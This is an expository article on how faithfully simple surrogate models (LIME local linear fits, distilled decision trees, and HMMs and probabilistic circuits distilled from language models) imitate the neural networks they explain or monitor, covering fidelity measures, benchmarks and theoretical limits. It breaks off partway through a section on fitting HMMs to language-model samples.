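# How faithful simple surrogate models are to the neural networks they explain or monitor

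## What surrogate models are and what it means for one to be faithful

A surrogate model, written g, is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, called the target model and written f. The target is usually a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, which nobody can read as they would a formula. The surrogate belongs to a family of models that people can read or that algorithms can compute with. To make one, a researcher typically runs the target on many inputs, records the outputs and fits g to them, though some surrogates imitate the target's internal states instead. Fitting a model to another model's outputs or samples, rather than to the original data, is called distillation.

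The practice is about thirty years old. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried trained networks, grew decision trees from the answers, and measured how closely the trees matched the networks. People now build surrogates for several purposes, one of which is to explain a single prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. The surrogate lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. An auditor wants to understand more than one prediction, and may look for a surrogate small enough to check in full. Other surrogates monitor or steer a system while it runs. Ctrl-G, the system described in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024), uses a small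 statistical model to guide a language model toward text that meets a logical constraint, such as containing a certain keyword. Sometimes the surrogate replaces the network because it needs less computation or is easier to understand.

These uses tolerate different amounts of error. When a surrogate steers a language model toward a keyword, the language model still writes the text, so a poor surrogate mostly makes the steering worse. But an auditor who approves a network after reading a tree does not examine any behaviour the tree leaves out. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has objected to approximate surrogates on roughly these grounds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) summarises her argument that the surrogate adds another layer of opacity and another place for mistakes.

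### Four families of surrogate

A local linear model is a weighted sum of input features that approximates the target model near one chosen input. The best-known method for building one is LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016.

A distilled decision tree takes each input through a sequence of yes-or-no questions that leads to a prediction. It is usually a global surrogate, which imitates the target over the whole input space, whereas a local surrogate imitates it only near one input.

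A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a sequence model in which an unseen state changes and emits one symbol, such as a word, at each step. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) explains that HMMs are attractive for modeling language because many quantities, including the probability of a given sequence, can be computed in time linear in the length of the sequence and the size of the model.

A probabilistic circuit is a network of sums and products of simple distributions whose structure allows exact computation of marginal and conditional probabilities. HMMs are one kind of circuit, and *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) treats them as such.

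People choose the last two families because they are tractable, meaning that they can be used to compute exact answers to a specified kind of question in time polynomial in the model's size. Ordinary networks mostly lack this property. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that predicts a label from a set of features. It can't sensibly be used to predict some of the features from the others, because it was trained to model only the probability of the label given the features. A circuit represents the joint distribution of the features and the label, so it can be used to make both kinds of prediction in one or a few passes.

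### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is measured agreement between the outputs of surrogate and target on a stated set or distribution of inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures the lack of it as expected squared disagreement:

D(g, f) = E over x drawn from μ of (g(x) − f(x))²

This measure is the squared difference between the two models' outputs, averaged over many inputs x drawn from the distribution μ. A value of zero means perfect agreement. Whoever runs the test chooses μ, the evaluation distribution, and it can differ from the distribution of inputs used to fit the surrogate.

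Several other measures are in common use. R² rescales D by how much the target's own output varies, so that R² = 1 − D / Var(f). A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the target's average output. (The same formula often measures a model against real data. Here it measures the surrogate against the target.)

For classifiers, fidelity is usually the share of inputs on which the surrogate and its target predict the same class, as defined in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023). This share is easy to understand, but it can overstate how faithful a surrogate is when one class is rare. If a target flags one input in a thousand as dangerous, a surrogate that never flags anything agrees with it 99.9% of the time. Some researchers therefore compute fidelity separately for each class when the data are unbalanced,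 according to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025).

When the target's output is a probability distribution, as with a language model's prediction of the next word, the standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P is the target's distribution and Q is the surrogate's. It equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. Each term is weighted by P(x), so outcomes that the target seldom produces contribute little. For example, if the target produces some event with probability 1 in 10,000, a surrogate could give that event about 1/19 of its true probability, match the target's relative probabilities for everything else, and still have a KL divergence of only 0.0002 (using natural logarithms).

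### One surrogate, two ranges of input

The function f(x) = max(0, x), called ReLU, is a component of many neural networks. It returns x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose this function is the target, and a straight line is fitted to its outputs on inputs drawn evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. Every input in that range is positive, so the best line is g(x) = x. Its error is exactly zero, both on those inputs and on a fresh test set from the same range.

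If the inputs are instead drawn uniformly from −1.5 to −0.5, the target returns 0 and the surrogate returns x. The squared error at each point is then x², which averages (1.5³ − 0.5³)/3, or about 1.08, over the range. R² is undefined because it divides by the variance of the target's output, which is zero when the output is constant.

More data from the first range would not have helped, since max(0, x) and x are equal there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the broader point that a learned model's perfect behaviour on inputs covered by training need not constrain its behaviour on the inputs it receives in deployment.

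Mixing the two ranges makes the problem worse. If one input in a thousand comes from the negative range and the rest come from the positive one, D is about 0.001 and R² is about 0.99. Most people would take these figures to indicate an excellent surrogate, yet it is wrong on every negative input. But a user who only needs to know whether the output exceeds 0.25 can rely on the surrogate, because f and g give the same answer for every x. A fidelity figure therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the input distribution, and is hard to interpret without knowing the measure used.

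Burger states the general rule behind this: if the inputs are divided into regions, overall disagreement is the average of the regional disagreements, each weighted by the region's share of μ. He trained a small network on a two-dimensional classification problem, picked 50 points where it was almost undecided between the classes, and fitted a local surrogate around each. Mean squared disagreement was 0.0536 over the full neighbourhoods, but 0.1094, about twice as high, within a distance of 0.3 of the chosen points. Only 4.3% of the test inputs fell that close, so they hardly affected the average. Points on a decision boundary are hard cases for a simple surrogate, and the ratio would differ elsewhere, but people tend to want explanations for these cases.

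Choosing a narrow μ can be reasonable. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) describes an HMM distilled from a language model for use only while the model trains on a fixed set of mathematics problems. Earlier work had sampled text without a prompt so that one HMM could serve many tasks. Here the researchers started every sample from a problem in the training set, let the HMM overfit to that set, and found that control improved. The same HMM should not be expected to match the model on unrelated text, such as a legal contract.

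A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to fit or test a model and those it later receives. A standard example, given in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, from concept shift, where the right answer itself changes. They also list label shift, a change in how often each answer occurs. For a surrogate, the right answer at x is by definition the target's output, f(x), which changes only when someone retrains the target. Covariate shift is therefore the main worry. Updating the target amounts to concept shift, and fidelity figures measured before the update no longer apply.

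A second difficulty with unfamiliar inputs is that the network itself may behave strangely on them. A faithful surrogate has to reproduce that behavior, even when a different answer would be more sensible. The fidelity gap measures the size of the problem. It is fidelity on familiar inputs minus fidelity on unfamiliar ones, so calculating it requires a sample of the unfamiliar inputs.

### Accuracy and reasons

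A surrogate can match its target closely and still predict real outcomes much less accurately than the target does. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The surrogate's R² was 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the actual costs, where the network reached 0.87 and an ordinary linear regression on the same data reached 0.78. Eshbaugh attributes the network's advantage over a linear model to the part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed. This is one modest dataset, but it shows that 92% fidelity does not guarantee 92% of the network's predictive skill. That should matter a good deal to someone who wants to replace a network, but less to an auditor, who needs a surrogate that repeats the network's mistakes.

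Agreement on outputs is also weaker than agreement on reasons. Suppose two features always take equal values in the test data, and the target uses the first while the surrogate uses the second. D is zero. The explanation is nevertheless wrong, and the two models part company on the first input where the features differ. Faithfulness is the broader property at stake here: that a surrogate reflects how the target behaves and why. Fidelity is one measure of it. (Usage varies. Vidal and Ferry keep the word "faithful" for surrogates that equal the target exactly over some domain.)

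Burger's experiments with census data show how loosely a surrogate's fidelity can be connected to the explanation it gives. He fitted several linear surrogates around each of 250 inputs, changing only how he sampled the nearby points. Depending on which columns of the sample he shuffled, the feature with the largest weight changed in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when he only drew a new sample. The surrogates' average disagreement with the target model stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so fidelity alone gave almost no basis for choosing between their explanations.

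Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, looked for the same split within pairs of language models to learn when an open model can stand in for a closed one. Their surrogates are large models themselves, so the study bears on simple surrogates only by analogy. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much each model's confidence changed. Across pairs of models, the median r² (squared correlation) was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. Part of that difference arises because the questions were easy to agree on. For one pair, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, r² on the answers was 0.66 overall, but when the questions were split by correct answer, it was only 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. When both models in a pair answered correctly, r² could be higher for the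 deletion effects than for the answers.

### What the tester can see

Which of these comparisons anyone can make depends on access to the target. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define black-box access as the ability to query a system and observe its outputs, and white-box access as full access, including internal activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model. Between them they place grey-box access, which offers some internals, such as log-probabilities. (Chlenski and colleagues count log-probabilities as black-box, so the boundary depends on who is writing.)

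Squared disagreement can be calculated from just the target's numerical outputs, and the share of predictions that match from just its class labels. KL divergence requires the target's probabilities. Some companies withhold these, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families.

More access to a model's internals does not always give better evidence about its reasons. Among the open models in the same study, attention patterns (a record of which parts of the text a model draws on at each step) matched closely from model to model, with a median r² of 0.90. But one model's attention patterns barely predicted which deletions would affect another model's answer, with a median r² below 0.01. Deleting sentences and watching the output measures that effect directly, without access to the internals.

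### Limits on what a simple model can imitate

The restrictions that make a surrogate readable or computable also limit what it can imitate. A linear model has one slope per feature, so it cannot bend at zero as max(0, x) does. An HMM carries information from earlier words to later ones only through its hidden state, so with 1,024 possible states it can carry at most ten bits. Designers can add questions to a tree or states to an HMM, but eventually the tree becomes too large to read or the HMM too slow to compute. Vidal and Ferry write the general problem as choosing a surrogate g to minimise L(g, f) + λR(g), where L measures disagreement with the target f, R measures the surrogate's complexity, and λ sets how much agreement the designer will give up for simplicity.

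Part of this tradeoff can be proved. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and shows that any explanation much simpler than the target must differ from it on some input. If a much shorter program matched the target on every input, it would itself compute the target, so the target would be simple too. The theorem does not identify the input where they differ, and that input might never occur. Also, a large network does not necessarily compute a complex function.

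Suzuki and Wang (2026) present an inequality in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that relates explanation length to the environment's complexity. A model's prediction error plus the length of a completely faithful explanation must be at least the complexity of the environment, apart from small terms. A model that predicts accurately in a complex environment therefore has no short, completely faithful explanation. They conclude that people should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, but someone must then decide in advance which parts those are.

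Leland and Choi (2025) prove the corresponding result for surrogates built to compute with, in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*. Approximating an arbitrary distribution, even to within a fixed error, is NP-hard for any model that can compute marginal probabilities efficiently. (NP-hard problems have no known algorithm that is fast in every case.) This result concerns the worst case, and the text a language model produces is far from an arbitrary distribution, so researchers have to measure how well a circuit or an HMM can match it.

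## Local linear models and decision trees: construction and measured fidelity

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) can keep its surrogate small because it covers only the area around one input. Researchers who extract a decision tree for the whole input space need a larger tree to cover it.

### Building a LIME explanation

LIME first represents the input as components that a person can understand, each either present or absent. In a text these are words, and in a photograph they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. All the components are present in the original input. The target model does not take this representation as input and may use quite different features.

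The program then makes perturbed inputs by deleting random words or painting over random image patches. It runs the target on each perturbed input z and records the output f(z), so it needs only black-box access.

Samples close to the original input x should count for more than distant ones. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore give each sample the weight

π(z) = exp(−dist(x, z)² / σ²)

where σ is called the kernel width. A sample at distance σ has about 37% of the weight of the original input, and one at distance 2σ has less than 2%.

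The last step is to find the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z′ is the yes-or-no version of z and the sum runs over all the samples. The first part is squared disagreement again, weighted toward the original input. The second part, Ω, penalises complexity. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for models with at most K nonzero weights and to infinity for all others. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so LIME picks K of them with the lasso, a regression method that drives weak weights to zero, and then refits those K by least squares.

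Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME recovers the right features by applying it to models whose workings they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews, limiting each to ten words per prediction, and used LIME to generate ten-word explanations. On average, these contained more than 90% of the words the target model had used. This is a good result, but the case was easy because the targets were about as simple as the surrogates. The test also measured only which words appeared in the explanation, not whether their weights predicted the target's output.

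LIME cannot explain some behaviour, however many samples it takes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned images as retro. No choice of patches explains this, because the tone covers the whole image.

### Kernel width

LIME needs an extra step for tables of numbers, because a number has no obvious "off" value. By default, it divides each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. The yes-or-no component then indicates whether a sample's value falls in the same bin as the original value.

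Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analyzed this procedure for a target that is itself linear, which should be the easiest case. On average, each feature's coefficient is proportional to the target's slope for that feature, so features that the target ignores get coefficients near zero. But the constant of proportionality differs between features. It amounts to the feature's weighted average inside the original value's bin minus its weighted average outside that bin.

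This difference can vanish when the original value lies in one of the middle bins. The samples outside the bin then lie on both sides of it, and at one particular kernel width their average can equal the average inside. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with ten features and the target f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂. At a kernel width of 1, the two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the target depends equally strongly on both features. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero, so someone who read only that explanation would conclude that the target ignores x₂.

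They also found that the surrogate's prediction at the original input was generally wrong, even with unlimited samples. They measured distance between the raw points, whereas the standard software measures it between yes-or-no versions of those points. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends the analysis to the software's weights and to targets built like trees, and again gives explicit formulas for the coefficients.

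A very wide kernel turns LIME into a global linear fit. If the kernel is very narrow, only samples that share every bin with the original count, so there is no variation to fit and the surrogate becomes a constant. LIME's default kernel width for tabular data is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or about 2.7 for thirteen features. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, consider this too wide to count as local.

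Kernel width seems to matter less for text and images once it is large. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports that widening an already wide kernel barely changed the explanations of linear targets. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that under a wide kernel, a patch's coefficient is proportional to the target's average output when the patch is visible minus its average output over all samples. This is easy to interpret, but it describes images with many patches missing, and the same patch may matter more or less in the intact image.

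### Why repeated runs differ

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so two runs on the same input give slightly different coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg proved an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the noise takes about four times as many samples. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, call this an illusion of stability because a different seed would still give a different result.

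How unstable LIME looks across repeated runs depends on the measure. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, compared the coefficient vectors from repeated runs by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Ordinary LIME scored at least 0.98 on all eight of their datasets. Yet in Burger's census experiment, drawing a new sample changed the top feature 8% of the time. The top feature can change even when cosine similarity is high. If one run gives two features the weights 0.40 and 0.39 and the next gives them 0.39 and 0.40, the cosine similarity is above 0.999, but a different feature ranks first.

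A stable explanation can still have low fidelity. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also tested DLIME, a LIME variant that fits its linear model to a fixed cluster of training examples instead of random perturbations. It gave identical explanations on every run, but its R² against the target was 0.26 on California housing data.

### Whether the perturbed inputs make sense

When LIME removes patches of a photograph, it has to fill them with something, and the choice of fill can greatly change the network's output. In an example from Sokol and Flach, the image network Inception v3 gave a photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. They covered all but one patch, filling each covered patch with its own average colour, and the probability fell only to 77%. When they filled the same patches with black, it fell to 9%, and the top prediction became Siberian husky. Average colours can leave outlines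 that the network still recognises, while black removes more detail but introduces new shapes.

For the same photograph, LIME gave the two most important patches weights of about 0.41 and 0.33. With the first already visible, uncovering the second raised the probability by only four percentage points, to 81%. Either patch alone was nearly enough for the network to recognise the dog, and a linear model cannot represent that because it adds the same amount for a patch whether or not the other is visible.

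Perturbing tabular data can produce impossible records. Burger added random noise to five features from census data and checked the results against physical constraints, such as that capital gains can't be negative. About 73% of the records broke at least one constraint. This happened because most people report neither capital gains nor capital losses, and noise symmetric around zero makes each of these values negative half the time, so at least one becomes negative in about three cases out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better.

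LIME's own generator broke the constraints in only 0.2% of records, but Burger tested it on a different set of six features, which did not include capital gains or losses. Records that satisfy the constraints can still be unusual, and a detector that flagged 10% of real held-out records flagged 36% of LIME's. Burger then compared surrogates fitted to LIME's samples with surrogates fitted to resampled real records, scoring both on real people similar to the person whose prediction was being explained. Mean squared disagreement with the target was 0.017 for surrogates fitted to LIME's samples and 0.006 for those fitted to resampled records, and the top feature differed in 90% of cases. The two sampling methods differed in several ways, including how far they strayed from the original record, so unrealistic combinations may account for only part of the gap.

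A developer who wants to know how a network handles corrupted records should include some unusual perturbations. But if an applicant asks why a bank refused a loan, an explanation based largely on people who couldn't exist is hard to defend.

### Growing a tree from a network's answers

Craven and Shavlik's 1995 method, TREPAN, extracts a decision tree from a neural network. Ordinary tree-growing methods run short of data as they go deeper, because every split divides the training examples among more branches. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a node and using the network to label them. It then chooses the test that best separates those labels. A test can be compound, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold, which keeps the tree smaller but makes each node harder to read.

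To choose which node to expand next, TREPAN estimates the share of inputs that reach each unfinished node and the share of those on which the tree disagrees with the network. It expands the node with the largest product of these two shares. This is a sensible way to raise average fidelity quickly, but it leaves rare cases until last. Suppose one region receives a thousandth of the inputs and the tree is wrong on all of them, while another receives a tenth and the tree is wrong on 2%. The products are 0.001 and 0.002, so TREPAN works on the second region first. If the user has capped the tree's size, it may never reach the rarer region.

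A reader can explain one of a tree's predictions by following a single path and collecting the conditions along it. Comparing that path with others shows which changes to the input would have led to a different prediction. Every leaf is a region with explicit boundaries, so an auditor can list all the regions and the tree's output in each. Verification researchers like trees as control policies for the same reason. A regression tree's predictions also stay within the range of its training outputs, whereas 18% of the linear surrogates' outputs in Burger's test of LIME's own sampler were not valid probabilities.

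A decision tree can need a very large number of leaves to match even a simple function. Suppose the target is the sum of d independent features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A linear surrogate matches it exactly with d weights. A tree that splits on one feature at a time and predicts a constant in each leaf has to approximate the slope with steps. With N leaves, its R² can't exceed 1 − N^(−2/d). For one feature, ten leaves are enough to reach 0.99. For five features, an R² of 0.9 takes at least 317 leaves and 0.99 takes at least 100,000. Even in the larger tree, a typical path has only about 17 splits, so a patient reader could follow one prediction, but nobody could check all the leaves.

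Trees fit some other targets better than linear models do. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two components is present and 0 otherwise, a tree with four leaves reproduces it perfectly. The best linear model, with all four combinations counted equally, gives both components a weight of zero and always predicts 0.5.

Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree perturbs an image as LIME does but fits a regression tree to the results, deepening the tree one level at a time until it reaches the fidelity the user has chosen. With d patches, the tree may need up to 2^d leaves, one for every combination of visible and hidden patches. The dog photograph has 11 patches, so its tree may need up to 2,048 leaves.

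The LIMEtree paper also describes a way to guarantee perfect fidelity on one image per leaf. For each leaf, the method finds the image with the fewest hidden patches, runs the target on it, and stores the target's answer in the leaf. A full tree with three levels of questions has eight leaves, each covering 256 of the 2,048 possible images, so the guarantee applies to only eight images. It may still be worth having, because the explanations LIMEtree derives from the tree's structure, such as which patches would have to be hidden to change the answer, refer to exactly those images.

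### Recent benchmarks

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured how well three kinds of local surrogate imitate a neural network with four hidden layers. Besides linear models and ordinary trees they tested neural decision trees, which begin as ordinary trees but replace each yes-or-no split with a gradual transition and then adjust all the splits together. The scores are R² against the network on perturbed inputs:

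| Dataset | Linear | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Covertype | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The linear surrogate explains less than 60% of the network's local variation on six of the eight problems, even though they are small by current standards. It easily beats the ordinary tree on the other two, Diabetes and Ames Housing, probably because the network is close to additive there and a tree needs many leaves to approximate an additive function.

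In a second experiment, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos added hidden layers to the network one at a time. They report that linear surrogates often fell below an R² of 0.2 once the network had three or more hidden layers, and that the fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or declined after two or three. Neural trees stayed the most faithful as layers were added. A decline with depth is plausible, but one this large is hard to reconcile with their main results, where the network has four hidden layers and no linear surrogate scores below 0.24. Depth alone evidently doesn't determine how hard a network is to imitate locally.

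There are two other reasons for caution. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos do not report scoring the surrogates on samples held out from fitting, and without this the more flexible model has an advantage. They also set the parameter that controls the sharpness of the splits to 1, which makes the transitions very gradual. An input one unit past a threshold gets a value of 0.76, where an ordinary tree would give 1. Every input therefore passes partly down many branches, and although the dominant path can still be identified, it does not determine the prediction as it would in an ordinary tree.

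Better sampling can help as much as a more flexible surrogate. GLIME, a variant of LIME that keeps the linear model but draws its samples differently, scored 0.83 on the breast cancer data, against 0.53 for ordinary LIME and 0.79 for the neural tree. It scored 0.91 on Ames Housing. Samples drawn closer to the original input are easier to fit, so some of GLIME's gain may come from an easier test.

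Shrestha and colleagues controlled for this by scoring every method on the same kind of sample. For each input, they drew 50,000 fresh points from the neighbourhood and computed the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the surrogate's output and the target's predicted probability. They compared ordinary LIME with LEMON, which draws its training samples directly from the neighbourhood, and with their own method, HF-LIME. HF-LIME samples as LEMON does but fits a piecewise linear surrogate, whose slope can change at chosen points. They made 90 comparisons, covering five datasets, three types of target and six kernel widths.

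HF-LIME matched or beat LEMON in all but two cases. On average, its error was 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON fits a linear model, as LIME does, but its error was 47% lower than LIME's. Much of the improvement over LIME therefore came from fitting the surrogate to the same region in which the researchers tested it.

At its default kernel width, LIME had an RMSE of 0.985 on a neural network trained on the breast cancer data. This is worse than a surrogate that always predicts 0.5, whose RMSE could not exceed 0.5 because the network's output is a probability. In the same setting, LEMON's RMSE was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287.

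Error usually grew with the width of the neighbourhood. For the neural network trained on the wine data, HF-LIME's error was 0.008 at a width of 0.1 and 0.203 at a width of 4. But for a simple statistical classifier (naive Bayes) trained on liver patient data, LEMON's error rose from 0.026 at a width of 0.1 to 0.295 at 0.3, then fell to 0.003 at 4. The most likely explanation is that almost all distant points get the same confident prediction, which any surrogate can reproduce. The error of 0.003 is therefore probably less informative about the patient at the centre than the error of 0.026.

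### No explanation suits every neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) argues that this dependence on the neighbourhood is unavoidable. It shows that LIME and seven other popular explanation methods all fit a linear model to the target around one input. The methods differ in how they perturb the input and measure error. SmoothGrad, for instance, adds random noise to the features and matches the target's slopes, while LIME switches features off and matches the target's outputs.

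From this they derive a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in the chosen family can achieve over the whole input space. Then for any explanation from that family, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least d. By the definition of d, the explanation's error must be at least d at some input, and any neighbourhood containing that input proves the claim.

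The function max(0, x) illustrates the theorem. Between −1.5 and 1.5, the best straight line is x/2 + 0.375, which is never off by more than 0.375. The line g(x) = x is a better explanation from 0.5 to 1.5, but it is off by 1.5 at −1.5. The distance d is zero only when the target belongs to the surrogate family, and then one explanation can be right everywhere.

The theorem doesn't show that the bad neighbourhood matters in practice, but experiments are more useful on that point. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a network that estimates life expectancy from 20 features of a country, then disturbed the features that each method had ranked as unimportant. If a ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. When they set those features to zero, LIME and the other methods that scale features down or switch them off did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad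 and plain gradients did best. Each group did best on the test that resembled its own way of perturbing inputs, so the choice of benchmark partly determines which method scores highest.

The two groups also measure different things. For a linear target with slopes w, methods that add noise recover w, while LIME, in the form Han and colleagues analyse, recovers each slope multiplied by the feature's current value. LIME therefore gives a feature that equals zero a weight of zero, no matter how strongly changing it would affect the target. These weights correctly show what contributed to the present prediction, but they would mislead someone who wants to know what to change.

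### What a high local R² supports

An R² of 0.93 on fresh samples means that a local surrogate accounts for 93% of the variation in the target's output for perturbations of the kind the sampler produces. The figure may be too high if it was computed on the samples used to fit the surrogate. Han and colleagues note that LIME implementations, as far as they know, don't hold out data, so a surrogate can overfit a small set of perturbations.

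A high R² doesn't guarantee that the surrogate is accurate at the input being explained. The best linear fit to max(0, x), with samples spread evenly from −2 to 4, has an R² of 0.93. At x = 1, the input being explained, the line has a slope of 0.74 and predicts 1.33, while the function's slope and value are both 1. In Burger's decision-boundary experiment, a skill score similar to R² averaged 0.74 over the full neighbourhoods but 0.26 close to the chosen points. At the points themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average.

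A practitioner can test for this with little computation. Comparing the surrogate's output with the target's at the original input takes no extra queries, because the target's output there is already known. Scoring the surrogate again on samples very close to that input, and then on similar real records, would show whether the original score depends on distant or unrealistic samples. Refitting the surrogate on a new set of samples shows whether the ranking of features is stable. Reporting the error in the target's own units also helps, because R² can be low when the target is nearly flat and the surrogate is off by very little.

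These tests still give evidence only about inputs like those tested. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine what a user can strictly deduce from an explanation. They start with all the functions the target might be, given what the user knows, and keep those that would produce the same prediction and explanation at the input in question. They call an explanation informative if adding it to the prediction further restricts how the target could behave on other inputs.

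By this standard, the target's exact slopes at one point are uninformative if the target could be any differentiable function, because the value and slopes at that point do not constrain its value at any other point. Günther and colleagues treat LIME as related to such gradient explanations and do not analyse it separately. LIME uses more information, since it queries the target at thousands of points, but a function can also vary between those points.

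The result changes if the user knows that the target is smooth. If its slope can change by at most M per unit of distance, a prediction based on the exact slopes at one point is off by at most Mr²/2 at distance r. A user who knows M can work out how far from that point the explanation stays within a given error. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying this kind of information with the explanation. Queries alone cannot establish M, because the function could bend more sharply between the queried points.

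## Hidden Markov models and probabilistic circuits distilled from language models

LIME and decision trees produce explanations that people can read, but they are little help with questions about everything a language model might go on to write, such as how likely a text is to contain a certain phrase. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives only the probability of each possible next token. Finding the exact probability that the phrase appears would require adding up the probabilities of all the texts that contain it. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^150 possible texts of just 32 tokens.

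A computer can do the same sum exactly and quickly for an HMM or a probabilistic circuit. The result is a fact about the surrogate, and it describes the language model only to the extent that the two agree.

### How an HMM assigns probabilities

For an HMM with h possible hidden states, the joint probability of a text x₁…xₙ and a sequence of states z₁…zₙ is

p(x₁…xₙ, z₁…zₙ) = p(z₁) p(x₁ | z₁) × ∏ p(z_t | z_{t−1}) p(x_t | z_t)

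where the product runs from t = 2 to n. Three tables hold all the parameters: a starting probability for each state, a transition probability for each pair of states, and an emission probability for each token in each state.

The probability of the text alone is a sum over all hⁿ sequences of states, but nobody has to list them. Let a_t(i) be the probability that the HMM has emitted the first t tokens and is now in state i. Then

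a_t(i) = p(x_t | i) × Σ_j p(i | j) × a_{t−1}(j)

Each step of this calculation, called the forward algorithm, takes about h² multiplications, and the last set of values adds up to the probability of the whole text. The algorithm relies on the Markov property, which means that later tokens don't depend on earlier ones once the current state is given.

These models are simple in structure but large. The HMM that *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* pairs with a 7-billion-parameter language model has 32,768 states and about two billion parameters, too many for an auditor to read as they would a decision tree. The parameters are split roughly evenly between the transition and emission tables.

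### Circuits and exact marginals

Each leaf of a probabilistic circuit is a simple distribution over a single variable. A product node multiplies its children together, and a sum node takes a weighted average of its children. *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation* (Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck, 2022) gives two conditions that together make every marginal probability computable in time linear in the circuit's size. The circuit must be decomposable, meaning that the children of each product node share no variables, and smooth, meaning that the children of each sum node all cover the same variables.

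Decomposability lets us sum each child of a product node separately. Suppose the node multiplies f(a) by g(b), and we want to sum over every value of a and b. Because the variables are separate, the sum of the products equals the product of the sums. This would fail if both children depended on the same variable. For example, if f and g are both the distribution of a fair coin, the sum of f(b)g(b) over heads and tails is 0.5, while the product of the separate sums is 1.

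In a smooth and decomposable circuit, a sum over a variable can be moved down through the nodes to that variable's leaves, where each distribution sums to 1. Replacing those leaves with 1 and evaluating the circuit once therefore sums out the variable. A conditional probability is the ratio of two such evaluations.

An HMM fits this definition. Write N_t(i) for the probability of all the tokens from position t onward, given state i at position t. Then

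N_t(i) = p(x_t | i) × Σ_j p(j | i) × N_{t+1}(j)

This is a product node with two children. One is a leaf that covers only token t, and the other is a sum node that covers only the tokens after it, so the circuit is decomposable. Every child of the sum node covers the same later tokens, so it is smooth too. The whole circuit has about nh² connections. (HMMs also belong to a family called weighted automata, for which researchers can prove some kinds of agreement.)

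### Fitting an HMM to samples

The usual recipe starts with text that the language model produces without a prompt. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, introduced it in a system called GeLaTo. They choose the HMM's parameters to maximise the average log-probability that it gives to the sampled texts. The KL divergence from the language model to the HMM is

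KL = E[log p_LM(x)] − E[log p_HMM(x)]

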